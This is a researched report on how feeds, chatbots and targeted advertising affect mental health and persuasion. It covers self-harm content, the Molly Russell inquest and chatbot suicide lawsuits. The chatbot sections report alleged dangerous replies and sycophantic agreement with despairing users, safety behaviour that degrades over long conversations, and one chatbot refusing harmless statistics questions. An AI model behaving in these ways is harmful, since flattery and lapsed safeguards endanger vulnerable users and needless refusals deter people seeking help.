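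This method, called difference-in-differences, allows for colleges starting with different levels of mental health. It assumes that without Facebook, average mental health would have changed by the same amount at both sets of colleges. On that assumption, Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD, equivalent to raising the share with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect was greater among students who lived off campus, had less money or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Braghieri and colleagues think this is because Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

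Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, argues that the assumption is doubtful. Because Facebook reached elite universities first and many community colleges last, the analysis depends heavily on comparing very different students. Students at the first group of colleges already had worse mental health before Facebook arrived, by about as much as Facebook's estimated effect. Dropping that group lowers the estimate to 0.059 SD, which is no longer significant. Dropping the last group also makes the result non-significant.

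Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could make the effect look too small, because its students were at higher risk and had used Facebook the longest. Eckles accepted that this could matter for estimating the average effect, but said that a group with a higher underlying risk is also more likely to follow a different trend. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids some of these problems. Eckles did not assess that comparison in detail.

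### The dispute over adolescents

Depression has risen sharply among young Americans since Facebook first spread. The number of 18- to 23-year-olds reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to figures cited by Braghieri and colleagues. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause. In his view, they replaced much of the time children used to spend playing and meeting friends, disrupted their sleep and attention, and drew some into compulsive use. He thinks social media harms girls more, partly because it encourages them to compare themselves with others. He also describes a trap in which teenagers who quit alone lose touch with their friends, so few want to leave unless others do too.

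The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that researchers looking for large effects had mostly found small or mixed associations, or none. She also argued that young people who are already struggling may use social media more, which would produce a correlation even if using it did them no harm. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

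Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge object that this average combines boys with girls, and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.20. That accounts for only about 2–4% of the variation, but Haidt argues that even a modest link can mean many harmed teenagers when nearly all teenagers use social media. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* observes that the two camps often report very similar correlations and mainly disagree about how to interpret them.

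Researchers disagree partly about which other influences to adjust for. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, says that time on social media has a predictive value of "basically zero" once researchers account for neuroticism, family life and school. Adjusting for family life is right if an unhappy home leads a teenager to spend more time online, but it hides some of the harm if time online causes the rows at home. Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data and found that the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, which is a reason to distrust correlations whichever side they favour.

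More data of the same kind are therefore unlikely to settle the matter. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) presents two large studies as further evidence against Haidt, while PsyPost's *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental* reports a small association between watching short videos and more anxiety, depression and stress. Time spent online is also a crude measure, since many specialists think that what young people do online matters more than how long they spend there, according to The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025). *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that the age at which they start may matter as well.

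### Trials of using less

Recent trials vary in how well they separate cause from effect. The weakest is *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, the study behind the article in The Star. According to its abstract, researchers observed 373 people aged 18 to 24 for two weeks, then offered them an optional week off social media. Without a randomly assigned control group, the researchers can't separate the effect of the break from the effects of wanting one, expecting it to help or having a better week.

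Experiments with daily limits on social media have had mixed results. In one trial, a limit of one hour a day reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety (Dolan, 2026, *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*). But four experiments with more than 870 students and other young adults found that limits of 30 or 60 minutes did not improve mental health (Dolan, 2026, *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*). The great majority of people given a limit exceeded it. These experiments are good evidence that telling people to cut down doesn't help much, but weaker evidence about the effects of actually cutting down.

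Cutting down may also work better than stopping. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones and others used them for one hour less each day. Both groups were happier, less depressed and less anxious than the control group, and four months later the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down.

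Few of these experiments involved children. 星島日報's *英研究指青少年限用社交平台 身心及家庭生活改善* (2026) describes an exception, a month-long UK government study of 13- to 17-year-olds. Participants had a limit of 15 minutes a day on each platform, a block from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or no social media apps. Their health, sleep, concentration and family life improved. The restrictions also had social drawbacks, according to eMarketer's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, which mentions participants who relied on Snapchat. The teenagers knew which restriction they had, so their expectations may have influenced their answers, as in the trial that blocked phones.

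Restricting one teenager at a time can't test Haidt's argument about the trap, because the teenager's friends stay online. Such a test could make quitting look worse than it would be if everyone quit together. A trial that assigns whole schools would come closer to testing the argument. The clinical trial register ISRCTN lists one on social media restriction and mental health among UK pupils in years 8 to 10, who are mostly aged 12 to 15. It received ethical approval in May 2026.

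### Use, ranking and deliberate steering

Evidence that using social media affects mood does not show that ranking does. Facebook had no feed to rank when it reached colleges in 2004, so any harm it did then must have come from something else, such as seeing other students' profiles. In the deactivation experiments, people moved from Facebook and Instagram to other apps, many of which also rank what they show. The effect on mood could come from differences in ranking, in the kinds of posts, or in the people on each app.

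The X experiment is better evidence about ranking, because participants kept using the same app and only the visibility of certain posts changed. It shows that ranking can affect anger and sadness for a short time, but it doesn't show whether months of small increases in anger would lead to depression.

Someone steering mood deliberately would also have to choose an emotion and move it in the intended direction. Researchers have already done this with anger and sadness on X. Facebook did something similar in 2012, although it measured only the words people posted. Fitting posts to each person's emotional weaknesses might produce stronger effects, but neither experiment tried this. Feeds may also be better at provoking some emotions than others, since adding or removing hostile posts didn't change how calm or excited people felt.

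A brief effect could still be useful to someone who can time it, for example to just before a person decides whether to share a rumour. The X experiment offers little support for this so far, since it found no detectable change in how often people reposted.

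## How feeds and chatbots affect people at risk of self-harm

A feed can seriously harm a few people even if it barely affects average mood. Those most at risk have often already harmed themselves or thought about suicide. Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, whether or not the person wants to die. It rarely has a single cause, and depression, bullying, loneliness and trouble at home often combine. Most people who have suicidal thoughts never act on them. Anyone having such thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Many other countries have similar helplines.

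### How distressing posts build up in a feed

Suppose a 15-year-old who already feels low watches a whole video of someone crying after a break-up. The app records the viewing time, predicts that she will watch similar videos and shows her a few, including some about loneliness and one about depression. If she watches those too, the next batch contains more on the same subjects. The app records that she watched but not why. She may have recognised her own feelings, worried about a friend or been too tired to swipe. A search for help can start the same process, because the app can also treat it as interest in the subject.

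*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that TikTok's feed can adapt quickly to a user. An investigation with more than 100 automated accounts found that watch time played a central role in the app's recommendations. Later research found that the feed often shifts towards a user's apparent interests within 200 videos. The median user watches about 90 videos a day, so would reach 200 in a little over two days.

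Moderators usually judge one post at a time, so they can miss harm that comes from many posts together. They have little reason to remove a single video of someone reading a sad poem, but fifty such videos in an evening may affect a depressed teenager differently. The user can press "Not Interested", although *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) notes that TikTok users have complained of seeing more of the same afterwards. The button also helps only if a distressed person notices the pattern and wants it to stop.

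### How many young people see self-harm content

The largest recent survey comes from England. *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (2026), by Bear, Soneson and colleagues at the University of Oxford, uses answers from pupils aged 11 to 18 at 49 schools and colleges, mostly in Liverpool and Oxfordshire. Of the 28,797 who answered the question about self-harm content in 2025, 34.5% had come across it online in the past month. Just over half of those had seen it only once or twice, while about 6% of all the pupils had seen it "several times".

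Among those who had seen such content and said how, 72.9% had come across it only passively, such as in a feed or inside an unrelated post, while 7.5% had searched for it and 8.1% had received it from someone else. 42% of girls had seen it, compared with 24% of boys.

Two thirds of the exposed pupils ticked the answer "It appeared in my feed or was suggested while I was browsing". Bear and colleagues treat this as exposure driven by algorithms, but the wording also covers posts from friends and accounts the pupil followed. The survey shows that feeds are the main route, but not how much of the content algorithms added.

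Pupils who searched for self-harm content saw it more often than those who came across it only passively, and they were also more depressed. For each standard deviation increase in depression score, the odds of passive exposure rose by 53% and the odds of exposure through searching alone more than doubled. This could mean that distressed pupils search more, that the content makes them feel worse, or both. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

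The survey also left pupils to interpret "self-harm content", so a recovery story and a post encouraging self-harm could both count. In an earlier round, about two thirds of pupils who had sought such content gave potentially positive reasons, such as finding support or people with similar experiences.

The Molly Rose Foundation is a UK campaign charity set up in memory of Molly Russell, a teenager who died in 2017. Its report *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens' exposure to harmful content?* (2026) reports that 34% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the previous week. It puts the figure for girls at 47%, only two percentage points lower than before the Online Safety Act's child protection rules took effect.

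TikTok was where 76% of the teenagers who had seen such content had seen it, which partly reflects how many teenagers use TikTok and for how long. An earlier wave of the research, by Revealing Reality (2025), allowed for this by comparing children who spent between 30 minutes and two hours a day on each platform. Among them, 31% of TikTok users and 29% of X users had seen high-risk content in the previous week, compared with 13% on Instagram and 5% on Snapchat. The charity campaigns for stricter regulation, so it has an interest in the result, but such a large difference between platforms suggests that some of this exposure is avoidable.

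### What test accounts can show

Researchers can't see inside TikTok's recommendation algorithm, so some create accounts that behave like a teenager's and record what the app recommends. Amnesty International did this in 2023 with accounts for fictional 13-year-olds. Within 20 minutes of an account signalling an interest in mental health, more than half of the videos in its feed were about mental health struggles. Within an hour, TikTok had recommended several videos that romanticised, normalised or encouraged suicide.

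Amnesty International repeated the exercise in France for *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). It used three teenage test accounts and included controls, according to JURIST's *TikTok 'rabbit holes' still drive youth towards suicidal content* (2025). Within three to four hours of use, the accounts had received videos that romanticised suicide (Amnesty International, 2025). When accounts interacted with sad content, TikTok more than doubled its recommendations of similar material, according to Yeni Şafak (2025). The 20 minutes in the first audit and the three to four hours in the second measure different things, so they don't show whether TikTok improved.

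There is less evidence of this kind about Instagram. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* cites an audit comparing Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds encountered harmful content sooner and more often than accounts registered to older users. This is troubling because platforms are supposed to protect younger users more, but the audit's category of "harmful content" covered more than self-harm.

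Test accounts can show how a ranker responds to a particular pattern of behaviour, without a user's friends or mood affecting the result. But they can't show how many real teenagers behave that way. A tester told to linger on every sad video does so for hours, while a real teenager also watches football and comedy, gets bored and puts the phone down. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) criticises the simulated behaviour in many audits as unrealistic, and finds that their results are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date. The surveys partly fill the gap by showing that many real pupils see such content, but few see it as often as the test accounts did.

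### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, from north-west London, was 14 when she died in November 2017. Her inquest is important because the coroner examined what she had seen online. In the six months before her death, she saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, of which 2,100 related to depression, self-harm or suicide, according to Malay Mail (2023). That is about one in eight, or nearly 12 a day. These figures exclude posts she viewed without responding.

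The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded in September 2022 that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". Two weeks later he sent the government and four social media companies a *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*. He wrote that Molly had become depressed and then developed a depressive illness. The platforms' algorithms had at times produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which she hadn't requested. Some of this material romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged people from talking to those who might have helped. In Walker's view, the posts normalised her condition, with nothing to balance them.

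The coroner found it likely that this material had harmed her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". That makes the content one contributing cause alongside her illness, but the finding doesn't establish how much each contributed or whether she would have lived without the posts. Coroners in England can't decide whether a company is legally liable.

Judson Hoffman of Pinterest told the inquest that the site had not been safe when Molly used it, while Elizabeth Lagone of Meta said she thought posts that the family believed encouraged suicide were safe, according to STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'*. This disagreement shows why removing rule-breaking posts is not enough. If a company considers a post acceptable, its moderators will leave it up, and its ranker may then show a depressed child many more like it.

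### Whether exposure leads to self-harm

Researchers can't ethically show harmful posts to a random group of teenagers to measure the harm, so much of the direct evidence comes from asking people how such posts affected them. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports on a survey of over 5,000 social media users. About 35% said that seeing or sharing self-harm content worsened their mood, and 1.5% said it improved their mood. Just over half said the effect depended on how they were feeling at the time.

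Among respondents with a history of self-harm, about three quarters said they had harmed themselves more severely because of content they saw online. The sample was unusual, since some 5,000 of the roughly 5,300 respondents had such a history, and people badly affected by online content may have been keener to take part. Respondents may also be mistaken about what caused their behaviour. An Australian national survey, *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, covered a broader group. Most people in that survey who had seen such content also reported worse mood, but only a minority said it had led them to harm themselves again.

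Studies that follow people over time can at least show whether they saw self-harm content before they harmed themselves. In a study published in 2019, Florian Arendt and colleagues surveyed 729 young American adults twice, a month apart. Those who had seen self-harm on Instagram by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts at the second, even after the researchers allowed for earlier differences between participants. This is better evidence than a single survey, but worsening mental health may lead people both to see more of this content and to harm themselves. Bear and colleagues also point out that people at risk tend to befriend others at risk, which can look like contagion.

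The strongest evidence for suicide contagion, the spread of suicidal behaviour through exposure to someone else's, comes from older media. In 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined studies of news reporting and found that deaths by suicide rose by 13% on average in the weeks after reports of a celebrity's suicide. Reports about suicide in general had no clear effect. Such findings are why journalists have guidelines against mentioning methods and against presenting suicide as inevitable or as a solution.

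Bear and colleagues see little reason to think that online content has less influence than traditional media. That is plausible, since a feed can show the same person dozens of similar posts, while a newspaper prints a story once. But unlike a stranger's post, a celebrity's death is unusual news that reaches millions of people at once, so the 13% figure can't be assumed to apply to what people see on TikTok.

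This evidence makes it likely that content that graphically depicts or encourages self-harm increases the risk for some people who are already vulnerable. It doesn't establish how many people are affected, or how much of their exposure comes from ranking. A platform could learn more by removing such posts from the feeds of a random group of users, much as Meta did with posts from like-minded sources in 2020. The experiment wouldn't require showing anyone harmful posts they wouldn't otherwise have seen.

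### Stories of coping can protect

Media can also reduce risk. The best-known example is a 2017 song that the American rapper Logic named after the phone number of the national suicide prevention line. It is about a caller who gets help and decides to live. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues studied the 34 days when the song had the most public attention. The helpline received about 9,900 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5%). Something else might have caused these changes, but both are what one would expect if the song had helped.

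Randomised trials support this explanation. A 2022 analysis by the same research group combined trials in which some people read or watched a story of hope and recovery. Among people somewhat vulnerable to suicide, the stories reduced suicidal thoughts by about 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide.

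The watch-time data that leads a ranker to show someone more distressing posts could also help it find people who might benefit from stories of recovery. Blocking every post that mentions self-harm would remove those stories and cut people off from others who understand what they are going through. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* found that young people were more likely than adults to use social media to seek support for self-harm or suicide. A platform therefore has to tell supportive posts from harmful ones, which is harder than searching for keywords, and some posts will help one reader and upset another.

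### How many chatbot users show signs of suicidal intent

A feed can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot replies to what the person has just written, so its answer can make that moment better or worse. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people fell into more than one group.

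Those small percentages represent many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. If the 0.15% estimate still held then, it would mean about 1.35 million people a week.

That figure doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because many people in any large population have suicidal thoughts. About 5% of American adults say they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, and some of them will talk to a chatbot because it is available late at night. The estimate could also be far off. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases, and that small changes in its method can alter the numbers a lot. Outsiders can't check the numbers without access to the conversations.

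### The Setzer and Raine cases

Several families have sued over the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots. The first case to attract wide attention concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had long conversations on the app Character.AI with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health.

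The judge let most of the family's claims go ahead and rejected Character.AI's argument that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contained no admission of liability. The settlement therefore does not establish what part, if any, the chatbot played.

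Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in the spring of 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach". According to The Decoder, they also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, despite concerns about its safety and tendency to flatter.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI also says the family quoted only selected parts of the chats, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal. Both accounts could be partly true. A chatbot can recommend help many times and still give a dangerous reply, and someone with a long history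 of suicidal thoughts may be especially vulnerable to it.

The number of cases has grown. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The cases were still at an early stage in August, when a different judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

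Eight US states also sued OpenAI that month. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models (their tendency to flatter and agree) as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. These too are allegations. The Raine case and the others may eventually bring out internal documents and complete chat records, which would be more informative than the excerpts each side has chosen to publish.

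### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond with empathy to people who mention suicide and to direct them to a helpline. But *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI published on the day the Raines sued, says that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

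OpenAI doesn't explain in detail why this happens. One likely reason is that an LLM bases each reply on the conversation so far. A reference to suicide stands out in a first message. After several hundred messages, the model also has a long record of the user's hopelessness and its own sympathetic answers, and a reply that fits this record may not be safe. Developers can also train and test models more easily on short conversations than on ones that last for weeks.

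Training a model to be agreeable can make the problem worse. If someone in despair says that nobody else understands or that treatment is pointless, a model that has learned to win approval may agree, where a good friend would gently disagree. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, LLMs learned to encourage harmful habits in simulated users. This shows how such a failure could arise, but not that it explains any death.

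The two problems can also reinforce each other. People who feel attached to a chatbot presumably have longer conversations with it, and its safeguards are least reliable in long conversations. Testing a model by grading its reply to a single worrying message would miss this.

### How well chatbots respond

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 30 suicide-related questions, 100 times each. Clinicians had sorted the questions by how risky an answer would be. None of the chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, but they responded inconsistently to medium-risk ones. Gemini often declined even harmless questions about statistics, which could discourage someone from asking for help. The researchers called for "further refinement" of all three chatbots, Fortune (2025) reports. They tested only single questions,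 so they couldn't detect whether responses get worse over a long conversation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. The updated model was over 95% reliable on a separate set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers.

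OpenAI deliberately made the tests hard, so a 9% failure rate doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad reply. The company says that failures in real conversations fell by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.35%, the remaining problem is much smaller than if it fell from 20% to 7%. The experts agreed only 71–77% of the time about whether a response was desirable, so scores depend partly on who does the grading.

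These tests covered models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had developed new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Independent researchers would need to repeat such tests with each new model, because an update can undo earlier improvements, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### Evidence that chatbots can help

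Chatbots have also helped some people. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot they had built and trained to provide therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Half could use it for four weeks, while the others waited. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, much more than in the waiting group. Part of the benefit may have come from getting attention of any kind, which the waiting group didn't get. Staff read the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or the chatbot gave an inappropriate answer. People who use general-purpose chatbots usually have no such protection.

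For a 2024 paper, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no question about this, so the true share may be higher. But it also had no comparison group, and it covered only people who had kept using the app, so anyone whom Replika had made worse would have been less likely to be included.

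Without a chatbot, some people would face a long wait for a therapist or tell nobody. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide would avoid some dangerous replies, but it would also turn away people who have just found the courage to mention it. The Therabot trial suggests that it is better to keep talking, with a person ready to take over. OpenAI has moved partly in this direction by notifying parents when a teenager may be in distress, and in February 2026 it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to alert.

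## Targeted advertisements, notifications and messages

People have to open an app to see its feed or talk to a chatbot, but a notification or text message can reach them while their phone is in their pocket. Anyone with a budget can also buy an advertisement in a feed they don't control. Senders can use personal data to decide who gets which message and when, which campaigners call microtargeting. Most experiments find that tailoring an argument to its reader adds little to the effect of a good argument sent to everyone, although microtargeting is widely feared.

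### How an advertiser reaches a particular person

A campaign for a new railway line can upload its supporters' email addresses to a social media platform, which matches them to accounts and can then find similar people to advertise to. The campaign can also choose an audience by age, location and interests. *Precision Public Health Campaign*, a 2021 paper on health advertising, lists Facebook interest categories as specific as herbal tea and breast cancer awareness, and reports that three other platforms offered similarly detailed options. Meta removed many options related to health, religion and politics in January 2022, but advertisers can still upload their own lists.

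Platforms also collect data on what people do elsewhere, through tracking code that many shops and websites install. An experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram found that losing this outside data would raise the cost of gaining a customer by roughly a third. The data helps by improving the choice of who sees an ad, not by tailoring the message to each person.

The campaign then tests several versions of its advertisement. Many platforms offer such experiments as a built-in service (*Experimentation and Performance in Advertising*). Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 tests of 617 advertisements by US campaigns, with more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements persuaded people more than others, but common theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which. Testing therefore helps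 campaigns, mainly those with enough money to show the most persuasive versions widely.

Finally, the platform decides which individuals in the audience see the advertisement. Meta runs an auction for each space, in which every advertisement gets a score:

total value = bid × predicted chance that this person takes the desired action + quality score

If the campaign bids $20 for a sign-up, the advertisement's score rises by 2 cents for a person with a 0.1% predicted chance of signing up, and by 20 cents for a person with a 1% chance. The second person is much more likely to see the advertisement, although the campaign targeted both. In 2019, Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought political advertisements on Facebook to study how it chooses among the people a campaign targets. Facebook tended to show the advertisements to people who already shared their political leaning, and charged more to reach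 people on the other side.

### AI-written variants

Campaigns used to need a copywriter for every version of a message. An LLM can now write hundreds in minutes, and the platform can train it on the results. In 2025, Meta researchers described an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to write advertisements, with a reward based on how often people had clicked on past ones. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, click rates were 6.7% higher with its suggestions than with an earlier model's, or about 20 extra clicks for every 300.

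This LLM learned what people in general click on and didn't tailor its text to individuals, but the ad auction can still personalise the result. If an advertiser enters twenty versions of an ad, the platform can show each person the one it predicts will work best on them. The advertiser doesn't need to know which version suits whom, or why.

### When tailoring can help

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. The possible gain is:

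gain = average effect when each group gets its own best message − average effect of the single best message

Suppose the railway campaign has two arguments and two equally large groups of voters. These invented figures show how many percentage points each argument adds to support:

| Argument | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper travel | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| New jobs | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

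Sending everyone the jobs argument adds 4.5 points, while sending each group its best argument adds 5.5. But a campaign that sent each group the other's argument would add only 3. Targeting therefore beats the jobs argument alone only if the campaign places more than 60% of people in the right group. If the jobs argument had worked best in both groups, using personal data to target people would not have helped.

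Real political messages seem close to that last case. Alexander Coppock and colleagues reported 59 experiments with advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign. The effects were small and differed little between types of voter or advertisement.

In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested how well targeting could work at best. They measured how a range of messages affected different people, used the results to pick a message for each type of person, and tested those choices on new participants. When all the messages concerned the same issue, targeting beat the alternatives by 70% or more on average. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues they tested, and targeting people by several attributes, such as age, ideology and moral values, worked no better than targeting them by one. "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," David Rand, one of the researchers,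 told MIT Sloan, the business school where he teaches.

### The personality advertisements of 2017

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known evidence for targeting by personality. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by their Likes instead. In a database of millions of users' Likes and personality test scores, liking "Stargate" was associated with introversion and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. The researchers bought advertisements for a beauty retailer, some written for introverts and some for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences.

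The campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality were 54% more likely to buy (about 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached, against 10). Matching made no difference to clicks. In a second campaign, for a crossword app, people with conventional tastes installed the app more than twice as often after seeing the matching advertisement (0.96% against 0.41%). People open to new experiences installed it slightly less often after seeing theirs (0.48% against 0.54%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

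Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the design could not show that matching caused these differences, because Facebook's delivery system did not decide at random who saw each advertisement. If students were the first to click on the extravert version, the system might have shown it to more students, who might buy more or less than other women whatever the wording.

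The published figures are consistent with this concern. In the crossword campaign's conventional audience, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people and the other reached 8,926. An even random split would not produce that gap, though unequal spending could. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results, but it remains hard to rule out. The campaigns also advertised cosmetics and games, which people choose more lightly than a political party.

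### Cambridge Analytica

By the time that study appeared, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was already selling the same idea. In the mid-2010s, it obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz that a few hundred thousand people took. The quiz app also collected data about their friends, which Facebook allowed at the time. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Cambridge Analytica used the data to predict American voters' personalities and worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed that it could sway voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company closed in 2018 after its use of the data was widely reported and several countries began investigations.

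Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data is well documented, but nobody has shown that its personality profiles changed votes. No public experiment compared voters who received its messages with similar voters who did not. Claims that it could control voters rest largely on its own sales pitch, and Nix had an obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. After examining the company's files, Britain's data protection regulator reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly standard and that its own staff had doubted some of its claims. Simchon and colleagues say that the company was also involved in the Vote Leave campaign before the Brexit referendum, but the regulator found no involvement beyond initial enquiries.

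### Whether LLMs make tailoring work

An LLM removes one practical obstacle to targeting because it can write a separate message for every voter. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used versions of ChatGPT to write advertisements and political appeals aimed at particular personalities or moral values. People generally rated messages that matched their own traits as more persuasive, though not for every trait. Telling them that an AI had written the messages for different personalities didn't remove the effect. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for political advertisements.

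But people can find a message persuasive without acting on it. In the strictest of these tests, each of 320 participants saw only one version of an iPhone advertisement and one version of a speech about climate change. They again rated matching messages higher, but didn't offer significantly more money for the phone or to the politician.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured opinions directly in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words for 8,587 Americans on four policy issues. Some messages drew on up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, while others used none. Compared with reading nothing, the generic messages raised support by 6.2 percentage points and the tailored ones by 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. On sanctions against China and support for NATO,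 the generic messages were significantly more persuasive. Giving GPT-4 nine facts worked no better than giving it one.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments may appeal to most people. GPT-4's messages may also have misrepresented what particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. A message written for a religious woman of 60 might annoy one who doesn't fit the stereotype. In a published response, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that ten simple demographic facts provided too little information for tailoring, compared with a psychological profile. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that campaigns have those facts but rarely have the profiles.

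The result that drew most attention comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents were given six facts about them. When GPT-4 had those facts, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such facts. This comparison does not separate the effect of personal data from the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with the facts than without them (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher with the facts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3% lower to 128% higher (P = 0.07), so the experiment is compatible with either no benefit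 from personalisation or a large one.

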